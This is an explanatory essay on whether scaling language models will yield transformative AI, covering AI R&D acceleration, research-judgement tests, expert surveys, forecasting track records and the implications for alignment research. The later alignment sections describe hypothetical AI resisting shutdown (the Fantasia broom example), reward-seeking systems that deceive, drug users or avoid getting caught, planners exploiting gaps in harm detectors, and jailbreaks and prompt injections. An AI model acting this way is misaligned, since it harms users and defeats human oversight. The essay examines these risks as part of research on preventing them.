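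Anthropic also tracks how often Claude succeeds at the programming tasks its staff assign. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. One weakness is that a Claude model rated the sessions. It counted a session as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. The AI judge for the RLI overestimated the newest models' performance by a factor of two to three. The same error here would mean a true success rate of about 30 per cent, but rating records of programming sessions is a different task, so the error might be smaller or in the opposite direction. Some of the increase could also come from overrating newer models, since the RLI judge's ratings had matched people's for older ones.

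Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) summarises METR's 11-week investigation of how much AI research and development had accelerated at Anthropic, in which a small team reviewed internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their previous pace on well-defined tasks, and tentatively credited AI with about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Depending on the analysis, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace, and it falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

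Even a doubling is a very large effect for a technology to have on its own development, but it is far smaller than the eightfold rise in code, or even the fourfold gain that the staff reported. One reason, according to Anthropic, is that people now have trouble reviewing code as fast as Claude writes it. If a tenth of the time on a project goes to work that only people can do, and AI makes the rest ten times faster, the whole project goes 1/(0.1 + 0.9/10), or 5.3 times faster. However much AI improves, the project can't go more than ten times faster unless people hand over some of their tenth.

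### Whether AI could find its own successor

Most prominent sceptics think transformative AI needs a new idea, but that is less reassuring if current systems can help find it. Sutskever, for example, estimated 5 to 20 years. If research moved at twice the pace he assumed throughout, the same work would take 2.5 to 10 years.

Sceptics can answer that AI has sped up the wrong kind of research. It excels where someone has already defined success. For example, Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a training program run faster, and the speed-up they achieved rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. Work like this improves the current paradigm, but a successor method might at first perform worse than existing ones, as neural networks did on many tasks for decades before they had enough data and computing power.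 A system that kept only changes that immediately improved results would have abandoned them. Developing such a method would require someone to judge that it deserves years of work despite poor early results. If models lack that judgement because of how developers train them, running more copies won't provide it.

Anthropic partly agrees. It writes that scaling may not produce good research judgement, and that a new architecture could then be needed, though it thinks progress is unlikely to stall in this way.

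*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested research judgement directly. Experienced AI safety researchers scored research proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals on which they had reached clear and confident preferences. Claude Fable 5, the best of the models tested, chose the preferred proposal 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing, although both were among the leading models on general tests of agents.

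With only 92 pairs, a score of 60 per cent has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so even Fable 5 might have been guessing. But the gap to human researchers is too wide to be due to chance, and the models' skill at other kinds of work evidently did not make them good judges of research. The test measures agreement with experts, who may themselves be wrong about which projects would succeed. This matters particularly when judging a possible successor to deep learning, since most experts in 2005 would have rejected a proposal to bet everything on neural networks.

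*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares AI agents' research proposals with the papers researchers later wrote. Where the two did not match, experts who did not know the source judged the AI proposals less feasible and less likely to succeed than the human papers. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI agents, because researchers seldom publish ideas that failed.

Models do better on other tests. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models and 24 human experts fixed research problems and measured how much computation their experiments needed. A model that matches the best expert's result with half the computation scores two. Since December 2025, the leading models' scores have doubled about every three months. Their final results, regardless of computation, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration. Models are improving much faster at choosing experiments that save computation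 than at reaching results that experts do not reach.

Anthropic ran another test on records of its researchers' work with Claude. At 129 points where a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, Claude Mythos Preview proposed a better next step 64 per cent of the time, as judged by another copy of Claude. At 127 points where the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20 per cent of the time. On this evidence, models would be useful for critiquing projects that have gone wrong, but an experienced researcher at their best still has much better judgement.

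The evidence on judgement therefore supports the sceptics' reply for now, but only in part, because people can supply the judgement themselves and leave the rest to AI. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude agents a problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one, and a score to maximise. Two human researchers had closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined working time and $18,000 of computation, though the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. A researcher with an unfashionable idea for a successor to current methods could have agents like these build and test it, which might once have taken a team and a grant.

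Computation may then become the limit. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the doubling at Anthropic as evidence against the view that a shortage of computation already cancels out the benefit of extra AI labour. He thinks the shortage could still limit progress later, particularly if the best new methods show their advantages only in very large models. Finding such a successor to current methods would take a lot of computation, even for a system with excellent judgement, because each serious test would require a frontier-scale training run.

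## Expert surveys, forecasts and their track record

Researchers who know the survey evidence well still disagree about what it shows. Sceptics cite a survey in which three quarters of respondents doubted that scaling would produce AGI, while optimists cite successive surveys in which the expected date keeps getting earlier. Both results depend heavily on whom the organisers asked and how they worded the questions.

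### The AAAI survey

Sceptics cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence conducted among its community for a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, 2025). Asked how likely it was that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76 per cent of respondents chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". The whole survey had 475 respondents. About 67 per cent worked mainly in universities and 19 per cent in corporate research, and roughly a fifth were students.

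Fewer than 475 people may have answered the question about scaling, because respondents chose which themes to cover. About 55 per cent chose reasoning and 31 per cent chose embodied AI, which includes robots. If AGI attracted a similar share, the 76 per cent figure is based on about 150 to 260 people. People with strong opinions about AGI were presumably more likely to choose that theme.

Respondents could also have taken "current AI approaches" to mean text prediction alone, the full recipe or any neural network. Those thinking of text prediction alone were doubting a strategy that companies had already begun to change, since OpenAI had released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. Some respondents were probably thinking of neural networks in general, since 62 per cent of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought that symbolic methods would have to make up at least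 half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning.

Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported the result as a judgment on large language models, though the survey question was broader. The article also mentions respondents who blamed the limits of scaling for the absence of GPT-5, which OpenAI released five months later.

The question also did not mention a date. Someone can doubt that scale is enough and still expect AGI soon, so the 76 per cent is compatible with the early dates for AGI that some other surveys have found.

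### Why one survey gave both 2047 and 2116

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports a larger survey, which 2,778 researchers with recent papers at leading AI venues answered in October 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047 of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A separate question covered the full automation of labour, when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The combined forecast for that reached 10 per cent in 2037 and 50 per cent only in 2116.

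In every survey, experts have forecast full automation of labor decades later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The gap was 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022, and later narrowed to 69. It makes little sense if occupations consist of tasks. A machine that beats people at every task a surgeon performs can do a surgeon's job, so full automation should come no later than HLMI.

Sarma and colleagues explain the gap between the answers to the two questions by arguing that full automation also requires companies to deploy the technology. The wording counts against this, because both questions included the instruction to "think feasibility, not adoption", though some respondents may have ignored it. Differences between the two groups of respondents are also unlikely to explain the gap, because Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random.

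The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about a job that is very hard to automate will probably choose a later date than someone who has only read "every task". Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, which may have added a few years to the gap.

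The method of combining answers can enlarge such differences. Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. If 40 per cent of respondents put a milestone centuries away, the average reaches 50 per cent only at the date by which the other 60 per cent are, on average, 83 per cent sure the milestone will have arrived (0.6 × 0.83 ≈ 0.5). A modest increase in very late answers can therefore move the combined date by decades.

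Grace and colleagues write that they "do not know" what accounts for the gap between the 2047 and 2116 forecasts. Researchers could find out in a future survey by asking half the respondents, before the HLMI question, which occupation they expect to be automated last. Until then, quoting either date alone as the one experts expect would be misleading.

A smaller change of wording also had a large effect. Grace and colleagues asked some people in which year HLMI would have a 50 per cent chance of being feasible, and asked others how likely it was to be feasible within 10, 20 or 40 years. The people who named years put the 50 per cent date 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away.

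### How answers moved in 2026

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel, known as LEAP, that tracks opinion over time through monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other experts and members of the public. The panel also includes superforecasters, who have unusually accurate records on earlier forecasting questions.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports survey results from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. If so, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a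 25 per cent chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

The panel also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver, where electricity is level 8, agriculture is level 9 and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Experts on average gave a 24 per cent chance to level 9 and 11 per cent to level 10, a total of 35 per cent for something on roughly the scale Karnofsky meant by transformative AI. Their answers on AGI imply only about a 20 per cent chance by 2039 (80 per cent of 25 per cent). The comparison is rough because it mixes averages with medians, but it suggests that some experts expect AI to transform the world before it meets the institute's definition of AGI.

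Opinion moved up slightly. Among people who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters of all participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

AI progress has been faster than the experts forecast. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. While the survey was still running, METR reported 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview. The experts expected the task length at 80 per cent success to reach eight hours in 2030, and the superforecasters expected this in 2028. METR has since estimated that GPT-6 Astra succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person about a work week. If its task length at 80 per cent success is shorter by the same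 factor as in two earlier Claude models, it is roughly four to eight hours. GPT-6 Astra may therefore have nearly reached in 2026 the level that experts expected in 2030.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented 23 per cent as the experts' probability of rapid AI progress by 2030, and 28 per cent as their probability of slow progress. But panellists had been predicting what share of the panel would later choose each description. Someone who was certain of moderate progress, but expected colleagues to disagree about what counted as rapid, could have answered 23 per cent while giving rapid progress no chance. The institute corrected the text after readers pointed this out. LEAP's AGI question also asks people to predict what the panel will agree on, so the date of 2050 may include some delay while the panel reaches agreement.

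### Who answers, and what an average can show

The choice of respondents can affect a forecast as much as the wording of the question. In the AI Digest's forecasting survey for 2025, half the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030. The organisers recruited them mainly through the social network X and an AI newsletter. Grace and colleagues used the same definition with a broader group of researchers and got a date of 2047.

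Older surveys had similar problems. In *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, Walsh (2017) found that 72 of the 170 respondents to a well-known survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had attended a conference on AGI, while only 29 were among the 100 most cited authors in AI. For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three conferences in 2018. Respondents at the conference devoted to human-level AI gave earlier dates than those at the other two.

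Grace and colleagues took more care, offering $50 for taking part, keeping the invitation vague and comparing samples of people who did and did not respond. Only 15 per cent responded, however. People working in industry were 61 per cent as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and highly cited researchers were also less likely to reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions and declined because he thought they assumed that AI might threaten human existence. But enthusiasts did not dominate the survey, since just 7.6 per cent of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive.

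Most survey respondents were AI experts who had not studied the question they were answering. Someone can know how to train a network without knowing how fast budgets will grow or whether researchers will find a missing idea.

Incentives may influence both sides. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who helped organise the AAAI report, told Live Science that AI companies had invested too much to admit a mistake. University researchers can rarely afford to train frontier models, so they have more to contribute if the field needs new ideas. LeCun and Chollet run companies developing alternatives, while Anthropic and OpenAI need investors to believe in the current approach. These incentives don't make anyone wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to the arguments than to how many people hold each view.

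A large sample reduces random errors but not shared ones. Suppose each of the 1,714 people who answered the HLMI question was wrong by 30 years on average, in random directions. Their errors would largely cancel, and the average would be off by less than a year. But if everyone also shared a bias of 20 years, perhaps because of surprising recent progress or the question's wording, the average would still be off by about 20 years however many people took part. The HLMI date moved from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after the release of ChatGPT, which suggests that large shared errors do occur. Surveys are better evidence of how much informed people disagree than of when HLMI will arrive, and they show that neither confident scepticism nor confident optimism is a consensus view.

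### Forecasts that events have tested

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they give a 10 per cent chance happen about one time in ten. Checking this requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known, and Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has few. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* provides some of these forecasts, from the AI Digest's survey of 421 people.

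| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named technology as the country's biggest problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

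The forecasts for mathematics and software were good, and the one for revenue was too low by nearly half. The forecasters expected human-level AI very soon, so their low revenue forecast counts against the common view that AI enthusiasts exaggerate its commercial value. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that both experts and superforecasters had also underestimated AI progress on three earlier tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

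The Riemann hypothesis surprised forecasters much more. On Metaculus, a website that collects and scores predictions from the public, the projected date for a proof was still in the 2040s in July 2026 and had moved to about 2035 just before Alpöge's announcement in November. Zvi cautions that many users don't update their forecasts, so active forecasters probably expected a proof somewhat sooner, but still well after 2026.

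A median of 2035 still allowed for a proof in 2026. If the chance is the same every year, a median nine years away implies about a 7 per cent chance in the first year. The July forecast looks worse, because its median of 2045 implies a chance of a little over 1 per cent for the months that remained before the proof. Claude did worse still when asked about a 40-day window. It answered 0.05 per cent and called anything above 0.5 per cent badly miscalibrated.

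Within a week of the proof, traders on a prediction market swung the other way, raising the estimated chance that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 from 5 per cent to more than 50 per cent. Zvi considers this an overreaction. Forecasts that change this much after a single event were based on little solid evidence beforehand.

### Predictions by sceptics and optimists

The table below lists six predictions from each side, with the Metaculus forecast for comparison. Each is a public statement dated 2016 or later that an outsider can check, and by the end of November 2026 its deadline had passed or events had largely decided it. The lists can show what kinds of mistake each side makes, but their totals cannot show which side forecasts better, because both lists deliberately mix failures that critics like to quote with predictions that turned out well or came close.

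This rule excludes slogans such as "hitting a wall" and "the game is over", which are too vague to check. It also excludes the May 2025 warning by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years, because that period has not ended. The other optimists are Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning; Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and founded xAI; and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind. They are optimistic about the speed of progress, but not necessarily about its effects.

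| Side | Who and when | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | Chollet, July 2017 | No amount of data would let a deep learning model turn a product description into working code | Wrong. Coding agents now do this routinely |
| Sceptic | LeCun, January 2022 | Not even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would learn that an object moves with the table it rests on | Wrong. Models answered such questions correctly by 2023 |
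| Sceptic | Marcus, May 2022 | In 2029, AI will still be unable to turn arbitrary written proofs into a form that a machine can check | Looks wrong. Claude formalised the Riemann proof in 2026 |
| Sceptic | Marcus, December 2022 | GPT-4 will still make things up and will not be AGI | Right |
| Sceptic | Chollet, December 2024 | o3 might score under 30 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 | Right. The released version scored about 3 per cent |
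| Sceptic | Marcus, January 2025 | No AGI in 2025 | Right |
| Optimist | Hinton, November 2016 | Deep learning will outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten | Wrong about five years. US hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025 |
| Optimist | Musk, April 2019 | Tesla will have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020 | Wrong. Its first small service began in 2025, with safety monitors in the cars |
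| Optimist | Musk, March 2024 | AI will probably be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| Optimist | AI Digest forecasters, early 2025 | AI will score 40 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of the year | Right |
| Optimist | Hassabis, January 2025 | DeepMind and a team of mathematicians will solve a Millennium Prize problem within about 18 months | Close. OpenAI released a Navier–Stokes proof two months after that |
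| Optimist | Amodei, March 2025 | AI will write 90 per cent of code within three to six months | Too early. Claude wrote just over 80 per cent of Anthropic's merged code in May 2026 |
| Neither | Metaculus, November 2026 | A proof of the Riemann hypothesis in about 2035 | Too late by about nine years |

The sceptics went wrong when they named something that a whole class of systems could not do. Chollet and LeCun both made claims about what more data or a much larger model could achieve, and within a decade models could handle the examples they had picked. Both could reply that today's models learn from more than the data they had in mind, and LeCun could add that answering a question about a table correctly isn't the same as understanding a table.

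Their successes mostly came from predicting that something would not happen soon, which is an easier kind of forecast. Someone who predicted every January since 1956 that AGI would not arrive that year would have been right every time, without learning anything about when it would arrive.

Optimists' forecasts were most accurate for mathematics and code, and least accurate for AI that had to work on roads or in hospitals, or match people at everything. This fits Marcus's view of verifiable domains, but it doesn't explain why AI companies' revenue grew so much faster than even enthusiasts expected.

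A good short-term record is also weak support for a long-term forecast. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmark results no better than people who expected it later. This finding weakens the naive inference, raised in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, that forecasters who were about right on benchmarks in 2025 may also be right about human-level AI, for which their median date was 2030. One reason for the weak link is that forecasters disagree about how much a benchmark score reveals about progress towards human-level AI. That disagreement is largely why Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expected AGI in around 2031, while Ege Erdil, a founder of the company Mechanize, expects it to take decades.

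## What the sceptical case implies for alignment research

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers and users intend, instead of goals that merely resemble them. Most alignment researchers now study language models. If scaling those models will never lead to transformative AI, then any system that could permanently escape human control would have to be a kind that nobody has built yet. The value of today's research depends partly on how much of it would apply to such a system.

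### Which research would carry over

Some alignment methods work only because language models learn from human text. For example, developers can monitor a reasoning model by reading the steps it writes before answering, since much of its reasoning is in ordinary language. They could not monitor a system this way if it planned with lists of numbers instead of words.

Shaping a model's character relies on human text too. Pretraining teaches a model to write in the manner of many kinds of people, and later training makes it favour a helpful and honest one. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It raises the reward r, a score learned from human ratings, but penalises the model for moving away from its pretrained probabilities p₀. The ideal result gives each answer y a probability proportional to

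p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a pretrained model answers politely 20 per cent of the time and rudely the rest, and the reward for a polite answer is higher by 3β. Training raises the polite share to about 83 per cent. But if a network that had never seen human text gave the polite answer a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, the same training would raise it only to about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁹. RLHF selects among behaviours a model already has, so it would be little use for a successor that did not start by imitating people.

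Interpretability research, which studies what happens inside a network, would transfer only in part to a different design. A detailed map of a transformer's attention would not help much, but some techniques, such as changing an internal value to see how the output changes, work on any neural network. Evaluation methods also transfer in part. The auditing tool Petri needs a system that can converse, because it tries to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation, but keeping some tests hidden from whoever is improving the system is good practice for any method.

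Scalable oversight is the problem of how people, or weaker AI systems they trust, can supervise a system more able than themselves. The problem will matter for any successor to current deep learning, but existing solutions may not carry over. In *Foom & Doom 2*, Steven Byrnes (2025) imagines an AI that keeps learning as it spends six months planning a company. A supervisor could not judge even one in a thousand of its decisions without first learning what the AI had learned, so checking a sample would take almost as much work as redoing the project.

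The oldest alignment questions depend least on the method used to build AI. In 2016, before large language models, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al.) set out five research problems about accidents, including accidents caused by giving a system the wrong objective. Taylor et al. described eight research areas that year, some about specifying the right objective and others about limiting the damage if it is wrong. They wanted solutions that would still work for far more capable systems, and rejected any that relied on a system not learning something it could find out.

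Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research expects much more of current alignment work to carry over. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 2*, he writes that RLHF, interpretability and control (safeguards meant to hold even against a misaligned system) should transfer straightforwardly. He also expects developers to use language models as components of the systems that succeed them. Much of his disagreement with Byrnes is therefore about what those systems will look like.

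| Research | If the successor contains a language model | If it never imitates human text |
|---|---|---|
| Reading written reasoning | Useful for that component | Little use |
| Shaping a persona | Useful, but later training may wear it away | Little use |
| Interpreting transformers | Mostly useful | Only general techniques |
| Evaluation | Mostly useful | The practice, but few of the tests |
| Oversight of more able systems | Partly useful | Uncertain |
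| Specifying objectives | Useful | Essential |

### The argument for working on existing methods

Paul Christiano, who later developed much of the theory of scalable oversight, made the original case for studying existing methods in 2016. He called AGI "prosaic" if developers could build it without any fundamentally new idea about how intelligence works, and he put the chance of this above 10 per cent. He thought alignment researchers could start at once, because their proposals depended little on the details still missing. Even if the details mattered, he argued, researchers could bet on the most likely design without wasting too much effort. If that design had a one-in-four chance of being right, knowing the answer in advance would make their research at most four times as productive.

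Christiano also cited urgency. He guessed that an hour of alignment work was worth perhaps ten times more if powerful AI arrived within 15 years, and AI that arrived that early was also more likely to come from known methods. He added that if the problem had no solution, people needed to find out early, because they would then have to rely on coordination to prevent a catastrophe.

If the sceptics are right, prosaic AGI will not happen, and research on aligning it loses most of its urgency. The remaining reason to do that research is Christiano's claim that any AGI will probably share important techniques with existing methods. This is plausible for the successors LeCun and Chollet propose, which keep neural networks.

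In 2016, Christiano expected prosaic AGI to come from reinforcement learning, and feared that it would maximise whatever reward was easy to calculate. His example was an automated company that maximises profit, and so learns to extort people and influence governments as well as to make cheaper goods. Chatbots made this fear seem less relevant because they learned mostly by imitation. If the successor to current systems learns mainly from rewards, this problem will matter again, and much of the work on chatbots does not address it.

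### Whether the need for a new idea buys time

Many people find the sceptical case reassuring. If AGI needs an idea that nobody has had, and neuroscientists have failed for decades to find the brain's learning algorithm, the danger seems remote. Researchers could then waste less effort by waiting until they know what kind of system they have to align.

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander disputes the timing. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something that has lasted t years will probably last about as long again. In a common form, the chance that it lasts at least x more years is t/(t + x). Transformers are nine years old, so the rule gives a 50 per cent chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25 per cent chance within three. For an advance as big as modern deep learning, which Alexander dates to 2010, it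 gives a 50 per cent chance within 16 years and a 25 per cent chance within about five.

These figures depend heavily on the starting point. Alexander's list of landmarks also includes the multilayer networks of 1967, and counting from those puts the 25 per cent date about 20 years away. The rule also uses no evidence about AI except its age. But the leading sceptics' dates are not much later than Alexander's. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* reports that LeCun thinks human-level AI could arrive within 5 to 10 years, probably through designs other than language models.

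A late successor to deep learning would give researchers more time before its discovery but possibly less between the discovery and a dangerous system, because more computing power would be available to scale it up. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, estimates that the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.5-fold each year, which compounds to a factor of about 58 over ten years. Alexander notes that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that the industry now has the computing power to do this much faster.

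Byrnes is sceptical about language models. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* (Byrnes, 2023), he argues that their limits are no reason to expect transformative AI to go well, and says he would worry slightly less if scaling them were enough to produce it. In a 2026 update he regrets the word "plateau", because language models may keep improving at some things while remaining bad at others that matter. He compares them to chess engines, which still get stronger every few years but are not going to take over the world.

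### Byrnes's case for an abrupt successor

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) argues from the human brain that a fairly simple "core of intelligence" exists, that language models lack it, and that someone will eventually find it, probably in 5 to 25 years. The cortex consists of roughly 100 million similar units, and Byrnes regards it as more or less one general learning algorithm. The design of the whole brain has to fit into a small genome. With the same brain design they had in prehistoric Africa, humans later developed farming, science and rockets, and nobody supplied them with training data from outside.

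He expects the resulting system to need very little computation. Even training it might take only one gaming graphics card, or a thousandth of the computation that language models used in 2022. OpenAI trained GPT-4 that year, and a hundred of Nvidia's 2025 chips could do a thousandth of its training computation in two or three days. Tens of thousands of groups could then train such a system, and policies that cover only the largest data centres would miss most of them.

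Byrnes argues that the change would be abrupt. Language models became useful early because they could repeat what people already knew. A brain-like system would have to work everything out for itself, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did when it learned chess and Go by playing against itself. For a long time, language models would outperform it at everything. Byrnes thinks that once it became impressive, only 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate it from superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at essentially everything. That might take two years at most, and the system might not reach customers in that time, so developers would have little chance to learn from its mistakes in ordinary use.

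The final step is about motives. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) argues that an AI can accomplish difficult things in only two ways that work in practice: by imitating people who accomplish them, or by searching for actions that bring about a result it favours. Imitation brings human habits with it, including ordinary decency, but search does not. An AI that searches could watch a man queue for ice cream and learn that queuing gets ice cream, but this would give it no reason to care about the man. A powerful search also tends to turn harmless goals into dangerous ones. If its goal is a happy user, it may find that drugging the user works best, and a penalty for lying can teach it to avoid getting caught.

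People also learn from rewards, yet most are not ruthless. Byrnes attributes this to social instincts, which he guesses correspond to dozens to hundreds of lines of code in the brain's reward system. He wants researchers to work out what those lines are before anyone builds a brain-like AI. If he is right, the sceptical case makes alignment research more urgent but shifts its focus from language models to neuroscience and reward design.

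### Objections to the abrupt successor

Greenblatt mainly objects that a worse version of any new method will come before the full one. Developers would combine the early version with language models if that worked better, and would first run it on huge clusters. He expects that someone would use far more computation to build a system that automates much of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Even the comparison with AlphaZero gives Byrnes limited support. Go and chess programs took many years to get from the level of ordinary players to beyond the best. Greenblatt estimates that going from the level of a skilled player to far above the champion takes 30 to 300 times more computation.

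Byrnes replies that adding imitation would hold a brain-like system back, because a language model learns to repeat a puzzling statement where a person would ask what it means. This is an intuition, and recent experience counts against it. In 2024 and 2025, developers made large gains by adding reinforcement learning to models first trained by imitation.

Another objection is that evolution built the brain through small changes that mostly had to be useful in themselves. A partial copy of the brain's algorithm should therefore already do something useful, which would give some warning. But engineers may discover the parts in a different order, and the algorithm, like a steam engine, may do nothing until the last essential part is in place. Even a simple core can also take a long time to develop. An expert could explain the core of a modern language model in about 30 pages, but it took many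 years of research to develop.

Byrnes's account of language models themselves is harder to defend now. He attributes their abilities almost entirely to imitation, with existing human knowledge as a natural limit, and cites an experiment by Yue and colleagues as evidence that reinforcement learning adds little. In 2025 he used the Riemann hypothesis as his example of a problem that a large reward does not solve. Since Yue's experiment, longer and more varied training has taught models to do things their base models could not, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 were not in any human text.

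Byrnes's warning about motives doesn't depend on that account. He argues that if language models get far beyond human knowledge, they will do so by relying more on rewards and less on imitation, and so lose what made them manageable. One reader objected that a model that starts from human text might keep human-like goals as it becomes a better planner. Byrnes thinks the influence of the text would fade over a long period of independent learning. Researchers could use existing models to measure how fast it fades, which is one of the more useful experiments that language models allow.

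### LeCun's objective-driven design

LeCun also wants to replace imitation with planning, but he considers this a route to safety. LeCun (2024) says future AI must be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he contrasts this with language models, which depend on fine-tuning for safety. His company is developing the world models that such a system needs (SBS Swiss Business School, *Yann LeCun Launches AMI to Challenge the LLM Paradigm with World Models*, 2026).

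In this design, a planner uses the world model to compare many possible sequences of actions, and chooses the one with the lowest total cost:

total cost = task cost + guardrail costs

The task cost measures how far the predicted result falls short of the request, and the guardrail costs penalise harm along the way. Suppose a robot can fetch a cup in 10 seconds by pushing past a child or in 20 seconds by going round. If each second adds 1 to a plan's total cost and a collision adds 1,000, the robot goes round. A prompt can make a language model break a rule it learned in fine-tuning, but no request can remove this robot's guardrail, because the planner adds the guardrail cost to every plan. According to Digital Watch, LeCun calls such systems safe by construction and compares the risk to that of air travel, which engineering and regulation keep low.

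One advantage of the design is that engineers could read the list of cost functions, change one and see how the plans change, which is much harder when a model's dispositions are spread across billions of parameters. Another is that they could test the world model separately.

But the cost function has to be right, and specifying it correctly is the original alignment problem. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* illustrates this with the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Suppose the broom's objective is worth 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 otherwise. A broom that assigns a 99.9 per cent probability to the cauldron being full can still raise its expected score by adding another bucket, and the objective includes no penalty for flooding the room. Mickey could add a penalty for spilled water, but switching off the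 broom would still lower the chance of a full cauldron, so a good enough planner would try to prevent that too.

Guardrails also need a detector that recognises harm in a predicted future. If a learned detector misses one harmful plan in 10,000, and the planner considers a million harmful plans that would save time, the detector will miss about 100 of them. The planner will tend to choose one of these because they take less time than the harmless alternatives. A better planner makes this worse because it considers more plans.

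*LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) concentrates on the part of LeCun's design that supplies built-in drives, comparable to pain or hunger in people. Byrnes accepts that the design might lead to controllable AI, but only if someone works out what those drives should be, a hard technical problem that is still unsolved. In reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* proposes changes to the architecture that might address his objections.

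The comparison with aircraft works best if the new systems improve gradually. Aviation became safe over decades, as investigators learned from crashes and engineers corrected the faults. Systems built on LeCun's plan could become safe in the same way if early versions are weak and their failures are small. If the successor arrives abruptly, as Byrnes describes, researchers would have no such period in which to learn from small failures.

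### Alignment for systems that stay roughly as they are

If no successor to deep learning arrives for a long time, alignment mostly means making existing systems dependable. Models need to be reliable, which means doing a task correctly every time, and honest, which means not asserting what they have reason to think is false. They also need to avoid sycophancy, which is giving in to a user's mistaken belief, and to resist misuse. Misuse includes jailbreaks, in which a user disguises a harmful request so that the model complies, and prompt injections, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email that an agent will read.

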